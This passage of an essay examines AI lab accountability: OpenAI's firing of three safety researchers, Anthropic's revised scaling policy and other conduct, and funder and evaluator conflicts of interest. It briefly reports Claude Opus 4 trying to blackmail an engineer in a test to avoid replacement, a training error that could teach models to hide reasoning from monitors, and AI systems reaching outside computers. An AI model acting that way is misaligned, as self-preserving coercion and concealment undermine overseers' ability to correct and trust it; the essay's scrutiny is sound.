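Less than three weeks after that promise, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. It also fired Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that Korbak said "talking to METR was my job" and that he was told, though never in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR.

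The three answered in an open letter on October 8. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking a story about the company's new models and gave an account of each dismissal:

- Korbak had followed the company's policies as they stood, at a time when it was still writing new ones for an investigation without precedent.
- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a commitment to keep AI models possible to monitor. He said that senior people at OpenAI supported this, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
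- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. The department didn't, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to give outside evaluators less access. They also said the dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure of the rules.

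The next day OpenAI called the three researchers' conduct a "significant breach of trust". It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that an internal memo praised the researchers' work and agreed with their recommendations. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an evaluator, but OpenAI didn't name the violated policies.

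*The Wall Street Journal* reported on October 22 that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

Disappearing messages complicate both sides' arguments. They can protect a secret from thieves, and Sutskever sent his memo about Altman in a similar way because he feared it would leak. But they also destroy the record that could have shown whether the researchers shared anything they shouldn't have.

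Either side could have engaged in mission-driven rationalization. Balesni said OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its own "near-term interests", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Someone who had broken a reasonable confidentiality rule for the sake of the mission might describe their dismissal that way, and so might someone wrongly dismissed for doing the job well. Managers could sincerely believe they were protecting secrets while getting rid of people who had become inconvenient.

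Many people suspected retaliation because of the timing, and all three had publicly called for a slower pace or warned about safety in September. But 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition for slowing down, so signing it can hardly explain three dismissals. Close contact with outside evaluators is a more plausible explanation, because it was part of Korbak's and Balesni's work and a real breach of confidentiality would be most likely there.

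Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, took a middle position. He didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such drastic action, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Sharing the design of an unreleased model would be a serious breach, but telling METR more than a manager liked about how the break-in happened would be much closer to what OpenAI had invited METR to find out.

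An independent reviewer could find out more without publishing any secrets. The reviewer would need the written policies from September, any surviving messages, and evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who had similar conversations with outsiders. The researchers addressed their letter to bodies that could ask for such a review, including the Safety and Security Committee. Paul Christiano joined that committee in September, but he would probably have to leave the choice of reviewer to others because he founded the organization from which METR grew.

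## What does Anthropic's record show?

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise openly, before it had ever had to stop training because of it, so the charge that it broke a written commitment is fairly weak. The evidence is better that its staff had led people to expect a firmer commitment than the written policy contained. In the same week, the company gave up its Pentagon business rather than drop two other limits, which is hard to explain if its principles are only marketing.

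### From holding back to leading

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It added that it had begun releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic's pitch to investors was different. The following month, the news site TechCrunch published parts of it, including a prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A company could in principle train leading models and release them late, but it would struggle to earn a return on them while customers couldn't use them.

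Some people had heard a firmer assurance in private. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had told him that the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen got a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat its rivals, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on most of the common tests.

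Many employees denied that Anthropic had promised to stay behind its competitors, and a private remark is not a published commitment. One critic who pressed them recalled being told to hold the company to its Responsible Scaling Policy instead, because that was an explicit commitment. Amodei now argues openly that a safety-focused company has more influence when it leads the field.

### What the company promised in 2023

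Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its policy around "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude at level 2. A model would need level 3 protections if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

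Anthropic promised to test its models each time their effective computing power, a measure that also accounts for improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. If a test showed warning signs and the next level's protections weren't ready, the company would pause training until they were. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In a footnote, Anthropic rejected competition as an excuse, writing that the danger of other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. It said it could imagine substantially loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

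In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended such policies in the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*.

But Anthropic also reserved the right to change the policy with its board's approval. When it announced the policy, it called the commitments "our current best guess" and predicted "rapid iteration and course correction". In October 2024 it added a broader exception, under which it might lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 still described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections.

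### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the stricter industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Situation | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
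| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | No general duty to pause; publish an assessment of whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Rivals are less careful | No reason to relax, except in an extreme emergency | May count in favour of going ahead, if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve |
| Setting safety goals | Required protections for each level | A published roadmap of goals that the company may revise |
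| Telling the public | Publish test results where possible | Publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| Preparing for a pause | Arrange finances to support one | No equivalent promise |

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. The first is if it has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is if all its close competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match them before going ahead.

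Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that this omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a strong competitor with worse safety measures. In that situation, Anthropic would have to publish its reasons and get the approvals in the table, but it could continue.

In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. This corrects a misreading of the policy but doesn't restore the old promise, because any company is free to pause.

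### The case for the change

Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who took charge of carrying out the policy in 2024, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He made the familiar argument against stopping alone, that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the US government had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the highest levels. The research organization RAND, for instance, had concluded that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

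The most detailed defence came from Holden Karnofsky, who had left Open Philanthropy and led the rewriting at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he argued that the old rules were making the company's judgement worse. If it declared that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would badly hurt the company. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

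That is unusually direct testimony about how motivated reasoning can develop inside a lab that presents itself as focused on safety. It also supports part of his case, since people may assess a danger more honestly when an honest answer won't shut down their company. Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked best when it set an ambitious but achievable goal. Anthropic adopted level 3 protections in May 2025 without proof that its new model was dangerous. He credits the policy with getting many busy departments to cooperate on blocking requests for help with weapons.

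Karnofsky and Anthropic explain the timing differently. Anthropic gave the political climate as one of its main reasons, but Karnofsky wrote that this was not new and that he had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He acknowledged that colleagues gave different accounts of what had changed, and he considered them all honest.

### The objections

The obvious reply to Karnofsky is that a safety rule is supposed to be a burden when it applies. If a company can't judge its models honestly because the answer might cost it money, outsiders have a reason to take that judgement away from it. Removing the consequence still leaves the company judging itself. Mowshowitz endorsed another critic's view that this would mean Anthropic's experiment in governing itself had failed, though gracefully, because the company had noticed the problem.

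Mowshowitz also objected that the new policy mostly requires Anthropic to make a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, and that Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument. A company that badly wants to release a model can usually convince itself that its argument is strong. In *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety warned of a "vicious cycle" in which weaker commitments speed up AI development and faster development encourages companies to weaken their commitments further.

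Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that he understood the change but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and nobody sounds an alarm. This is close to normalization of deviance. The old thresholds forced a decision at a set point, whereas each new risk report can describe a slightly worse situation than the last.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was less charitable, calling the revision "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business" in remarks the institute republished. Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors less than two weeks earlier, so it evidently didn't need the announcement to attract money that month.

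### Broken promise or open revision?

Anthropic had clearly made a commitment. It used the word "commit" in its 2023 policy and recommended the pledge to a government. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an outside research group, also read the 2023 policy as a commitment to pause.

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic also revised the pledge before it applied. No model had officially reached the levels at which the company expected to be unable to comply, but Anthropic made that determination itself. Two weeks before the revision, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Despite finding that the model had not crossed the threshold, it still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

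Anthropic has sometimes changed other parts of the policy closer to the time they applied. In 2024 it found that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It disclosed both facts and said the longer interval would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it put its level 3 security standard into force, it narrowed the standard to exclude more kinds of attack by insiders. These changes were public and had plausible reasons, but a company that adjusts a standard just before having to meet it should expect people to doubt the standard.

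The hardest of the five checks for Anthropic to pass is whether the people who relied on the pledge knew what it meant. The company published the new text, a list of changes and its reasons, which is far better notice than a quiet edit to a web page. But in a comment on Karnofsky's post, the critic who had pressed employees about racing wrote that staff had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic "to a mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens even if he later wanted to, and a pledge of this kind is worthless if the person who made it can undo it.

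Karnofsky largely conceded the point about the impression and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He also wrote that the policy had "always" contained language allowing for a change if rivals didn't adopt similar limits. That fits the October 2024 version much better than the first, whose emergency exception was far narrower. Hubinger has replied that in 2023 he was defending the clarity of the policy's conditions for pausing, not claiming that those conditions would never change. Karnofsky has also said that he has seen few specific examples of people making important decisions because of a particular promise.

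The reasons for the change plainly served the company's interests, since it could keep training and selling models. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his household has a great deal of money at stake. But he had helped develop the idea of such policies before he joined the company, which gave him some reason to defend the original policy.

On the final check, the ethical question does appear in the record. Karnofsky complained that many people saw any loosening as "inherently dishonorable" and wanted them to judge each change on its merits. This is the main disagreement between him and his critics. He treats the policy as a tool for reducing risk, which a company should replace when it finds a better one. His critics think the company owed something to people who had relied on the policy, even if the replacement is better. He devotes many pages of his post to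 whether the replacement is better and only a few sentences to whether those people were owed anything.

Ethical fading poorly describes the policy change, because the people involved knew that others would see a broken promise and argued about it in public. Anthropic revised the written policy openly, but in doing so it broke the understanding that some employees had created around it. Mission-driven rationalization may have made that easier to accept, though a sincere belief that the old rule was harming safety would explain the public record about as well.

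### Exit agreements, Gulf money and effective altruism

Anthropic's exit agreements are harder to defend. In July 2024, weeks after the scandal over OpenAI's treatment of departing staff, a critic wrote online that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements that employees had to keep secret. Co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. He said the company now recognized that this conflicted with its mission, had begun removing the terms in June, and wouldn't enforce existing ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

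McCandlish added that Anthropic had never threatened anyone's vested equity, which is an important difference from OpenAI. He also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a critic's claim that calling the agreements unclear was "a straightforward lie", because former employees said the secrecy clauses were explicit. If the former employees are right, Anthropic misdescribed the practice while correcting it.

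Anthropic's current policy forbids non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that the terms exist. The company's earlier use of non-disparagement terms fits ethical fading better than its revision of the safety policy does. The company called the terms "standard", and until OpenAI's version became a scandal, apparently nobody with the power to remove them asked whether an organization founded on candour about AI risk should use them.

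In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The memo shows the opposite of ethical fading, because Amodei discussed the ethical compromise at length. He acknowledged that the deal would probably enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought the region could supply more than $100 billion, and that without that money Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier. He wrote that the principle "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was difficult to run a business on.

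Amodei had warned about authoritarian governments gaining power through AI, so critics accused him of hypocrisy. He anticipated the charge in the memo and distinguished taking purely financial investment from building data centres in the Gulf, which would give those governments more control over the technology. He also argued that a company can consistently support banning something and then do it reluctantly when the ban fails and everyone else does it.

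That reasoning is logically correct. It also underlies the new safety policy, and it can excuse nearly anything that competitors do first. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an investment round that September. Anthropic had not published a promise to refuse such money, so accepting it compromised the company's stated values but did not breach a commitment.

The dispute over effective altruism is about whether Anthropic has been candid about its ties to the movement. In a WIRED profile published in March 2025, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and didn't identify with the term, which she thought was somewhat outdated. Critics found this misleading because her husband had co-founded Open Philanthropy, several early employees came from the movement, and the company's early investors included Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried.

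The evidence better supports calling her statement about her own identity evasive than calling it a lie. The statement may well be true, since people can have many friends in a movement without belonging to it, and after FTX collapsed there were honest reasons to reject the label as well as convenient ones. But it left out most of the facts a reader would need to understand where Anthropic's people, money and ideas came from.

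### Two resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026, about two weeks before the company revised its policy. In a public letter he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and several other crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and at the company, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

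The letter reads almost like a textbook description of goal pressure. But Sharma named no decision, promise or person, and he said he was leaving partly to write and perhaps to study poetry. Anthropic thanked him for his work and told CNN that he had not been its head of safety. His letter is evidence that a well-placed employee felt pressure to compromise, but it doesn't establish whether the company gave in on anything important.

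Jacob Coxon was more direct in his criticism when he resigned in September. Fortune (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic and believed both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, Coxon said neither company was "acting responsibly" and accused them of "gambling with our lives". He cited recent incidents in which AI systems had gained access to outside computers.

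Coxon's comparison is more valuable than most because he had seen two labs from the inside. He also gave up a job at a company that was preparing to go public. Still, his main charge is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. That same month, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, but he did not agree that Anthropic should stop alone.

### Refusing the Pentagon

The best evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to keep a principle comes from its dispute with the American military. Anthropic's contract barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave the company until that Friday to agree.

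Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The contract was worth at most $200 million, but the label also threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors. The company's finance chief told a court that Anthropic could lose billions in revenue that year.

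Pentagon officials made a plausible case that the law already restricted surveillance and that a private supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that an appeals court had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, another federal court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

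Downloads of Claude surged after the refusal, and many employees and customers admired the company for it. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on those benefits beforehand, while the threats were explicit. A company that used ethics purely as a sales tool would probably have accepted vaguer wording, as the Pentagon's other suppliers did.

Anthropic published its weaker safety policy on the day of the meeting with Hegseth. A spokeswoman said the two matters were unrelated, according to TBPN Digest (2026), and Karnofsky's year of work on the revision supports her account. Anthropic weakened this policy but kept its limits on military use, perhaps because the two promises required different sacrifices. It could enforce the military limits by refusing to sign a contract and still have a business, while a long pause in training might have ended its place among the leading labs. The record suggests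 that Anthropic will give up a lot of money for its principles, but not its position at the frontier.

### Publishing bad news about itself

Anthropic also publishes findings that embarrass it. In May 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional test, often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Few customers would have discovered this behaviour themselves, but Anthropic's report made it news around the world. In a review of its first year under the safety policy, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short, including tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

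In spring 2026 Anthropic disclosed a more serious mistake. A technical error had exposed some of its models' written reasoning to the system that scored their answers during training. The error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it had also affected earlier models. Researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. The error therefore weakened one of Anthropic's safety checks.

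Disclosure doesn't excuse the mistake, which critics took as evidence of careless processes. Looking honest also helps Anthropic's reputation, and the company still chooses what to reveal. But a firm affected by ethical fading would be expected to treat such an error as a technical detail and leave it out. Mowshowitz quoted a reader who was struck by how critical an internal team had been of the company's report on sabotage risks. Publishing internal criticism is a good sign because it shows that employees could object and that managers let outsiders see the objection.

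Anthropic's decision to hold back its most powerful model in 2026 is more ambiguous. It withheld the model on safety grounds, then released a version of it four days before filing to sell shares to the public, as The Next Web noted in June. The delay had a commercial cost. The timing of the release is a reason to ask what had changed in the safety case, but it doesn't prove that the share sale prompted the release.

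### The charges in the MisAnthropic Statement

Critics combined many of these complaints in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories make several charges in three sentences, and the evidence is stronger for some charges than for others.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better ones. The organizers write that Anthropic warns it could put power in too few hands and leave people unable to control AI, yet "races to build it first". This is broadly accurate, since Amodei has given the warning many times and the company competes for the lead. According to Constantin, the organizers added that Anthropic presents the same capability to investors as a core advantage. Whether this is hypocrisy depends on whether a careful company makes the race safer by joining it.

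The signatories also accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It certainly does, but a company that really was safer would do the same, so this counts against Anthropic only if the branding misleads people. The branding did mislead some people about the pledge to pause, by Karnofsky's own account of the impression the company gave.

Anthropic has been accused of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Weakened" is fair, but "quietly" is wrong about the February revision, which Anthropic announced with an interview, a blog post and a full list of changes. "Quietly" better describes an earlier change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its level 4 tests before it first trained a level 3 model. Obsolete reported in May 2025 that the company had since dropped this promise and that its page of updates didn't highlight the change, though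 a marked-up copy linked from the page did show it.

The charge that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" is the least clear, because people can sign it while objecting to nearly opposite things. The Center for AI Safety accuses the company of weakening safety bills, while signatories who want faster AI development tend to think it favours rules that burden smaller competitors. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to remove parts of a safety bill, SB 1047, including penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 the company endorsed SB 53, which binds Anthropic as well as its rivals.

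Whether Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" depends on what "safe" means. Karnofsky himself doubts that voluntary policies can keep the risks low, and Anthropic's new policy rests on the premise that one company can't make the industry safe, so the company comes close to agreeing that it isn't safe by an absolute standard. If "safe" means more careful than its competitors, the Pentagon dispute and the published errors count in its favour, though they don't settle the comparison.

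Anthropic has been accused of trying to amass power, but the record doesn't establish its motive. A company that only wanted power would have had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the Pentagon. But people can sincerely want to protect the world and also want to be the ones who do it. People who think Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes catastrophe less likely can argue that the February revision removed a rule that might have forced the more careful competitor out of the race, while those who think racing is the main danger can argue that it removed the one promise that made the company different. Both groups have reason to object to the secret exit terms and the overstated pledge.

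## Can funders and evaluators judge the companies their money comes from?

Many of the outsiders who could help settle these disputes are partly funded by money made from AI companies. A nonprofit that checks a lab's claims may take grants from people who invested in the lab or donations from its employees. Such funding is more common than direct payment, and very few outsiders are paid by a lab to judge its safety. Research on pollution audits and drug trials shows that financial dependence can badly distort findings, but nobody has yet measured whether it has done so in AI safety.

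### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers, collects estimates of giving by eleven funders. Coefficient accounts for about 72% of their combined total for 2025 and about 56% of what they expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Link to AI companies |
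|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Main donors were early investors in Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises wealthy donors, and may attract lab employees' money |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Also makes for-profit investments in its areas of interest |
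| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, pays for it |
| Six smaller funders | about $30 million | about $50 million | Varied |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another. Coefficient, whose $1 billion comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, probably has more influence than its share of the funding suggests. Its staff also advise dozens of other AI safety funders, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

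Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to deal with their conflict of interest. In 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, which they haven't named, so that they wouldn't profit personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). They still have a reason to want Anthropic to do well, because the nonprofit will have more to give away if it does. Coefficient also has AI investments and has promised some of the future proceeds to buy mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

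Donations from Anthropic's own people could soon be far larger than any of these sums. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the November 2026 listing price. One per cent of that would exceed everything Coefficient expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the company's listing documents describe the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders haven't decided who will get the money or when.

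Employees have made firmer arrangements. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme through which they have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion. Anthropic matches each pledged share with three more for longer-serving employees and one more for newer ones, which would add about $53 billion. It has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027.

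Much of this money will go to global health, animal welfare and other causes unrelated to judging AI companies. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, and until the donors decide, nearly every AI safety group has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

The size of the gifts also depends on Anthropic's share price. When the shares fell from about $95 to $87.64 within days of the listing, the estimated value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match fell by $12 billion, more than six times what the whole field expected to spend in 2026. An evaluator whose report alarmed investors could therefore reduce the donations that it and organizations close to it hoped to receive.

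### Who knows whom

The funders and the labs also share people. Karnofsky moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, where his wife is president. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he made the same move after almost seven years at the funder, where he had led research on its basic beliefs about AI. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote one of that research team's best-known reports, is now at the evaluator METR.

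METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it worked in a research centre shared with lab staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the disclosure and argues that METR would probably fail the legal standard for a financial auditor, who would have to step aside after living with or dating someone at the audited company. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it.

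These ties are useful. People who understand how a lab trains its models have often worked at one or know someone who does, and a funder who knows the researchers can spot a good project early. But when evaluators with friends at the lab decide how harshly to write, they have to consider both the evidence and the risk that a critical report may damage a friendship or a working relationship.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone investigating a grant to keep a list of relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests. The legal team then decides whether disclosing a conflict to the other approvers is enough or the person should step aside. The policy defines a conflict as one between an individual's private interests and their job, so it works best when a colleague without the same conflict can take over. It does much less about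 an interest or belief that nearly everyone in the office shares.

### How money can bend judgement without an order

A funder's money can affect what people find without any threats, and the influence can begin before a project exists. Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications, so its staff's idea of useful work helps determine which organizations get founded. Researchers who do write proposals know what has won money before. They may never write one to investigate whether a lab should lose its licence to operate, because a plan to improve the lab's safety tests looks more fundable.

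Hiring can narrow the range of views further. An evaluator that needs Anthropic's cooperation has good practical reasons to choose people who get on with Anthropic's staff, and someone who thinks the company shouldn't exist is unlikely to apply. The people it hires may also hope to work at a lab one day. Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes AEF-1, a standard that a group of AI evaluators wrote to protect their independence, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access next time.

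In the last stage, people leave things out. An evaluator can report every test result accurately but omit the recommendation that the lab delay its model, because recommendations seem outside its remit. A charity can decline to sign an open letter because the wording is a little strong. Each choice is defensible, and inside the organization it looks like a question of scope or tone. Ethical fading occurs when nobody asks whether the organization would make the same choice with a different donor.

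Even an imagined client can bias an auditor's judgement. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. On average, those who imagined working for the company were 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules, even though they had no fee to lose and nobody had told them what to find. The judgements were hypothetical, so the size of the effect in a real audit could be quite different.

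Some critics say that fear of losing money already silences people in AI safety. Dan Hendrycks claimed that some groups privately backed *The MisAnthropic Statement* but feared losing funding. He didn't name the groups, so outsiders can't ask them whether this is true or whose money they feared losing. The claim is believable given how few large funders there are, but Hendrycks organized the statement and had an interest in explaining why more groups hadn't signed.

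Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. She said Coefficient didn't fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests", as the AI news site Transformer reported in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Coefficient could have refused for that reason, or because it sincerely believes street protests don't work. Transformer disclosed in the article that Coefficient is its main funder.

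### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment arrangements matter comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator. The state required heavily polluting plants to get a yearly audit from a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose the client.

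The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

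To check the plants' actual emissions, they took similar measurements at plants in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The true figure was 59%. An implausible number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

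This experiment is much stronger evidence than a scandal or a laboratory game. It took place in a real industry, with regulators and livelihoods at stake, and the random assignment makes the new rules the likely cause of the improvement. But the researchers changed the rules all at once, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the central pool and how much from the repeated measurements. Central funding might do little if nobody checks the work.

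The comparison with AI is closest where a lab chooses its evaluator and pays for the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic does both with the consulting firm Accenture, and that it conceded when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a version of the Gujarat pool that leading AI companies would all pay into. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of those companies, would start the fund. The plants in Gujarat had no say over their pool, which may have mattered as much as the pooling.

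AI evaluators also rely more on judgement than the Gujarat auditors did. A technician can measure smoke again the next day and compare the number with a legal limit, but two honest evaluators could disagree about whether an AI model would resist its developers' control. Outright falsehoods of the kind those auditors told should be rarer among AI evaluators, who publish their methods and care about their reputations. Subtler bias may be harder to find, because there is often no correct measurement to check the report against.

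### Drugs that win their makers' trials

Medical research is a better guide to what happens when the work is technically good. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and three colleagues, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

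The industry-funded studies scored about as well as the others on standard checks of study quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. These checks didn't support sloppy or dishonest science as the explanation for the bias, which seems to enter elsewhere. A company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's, choose the outcome on which it expects to do best, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The review also found that conclusions matched results less often in industry-funded studies.

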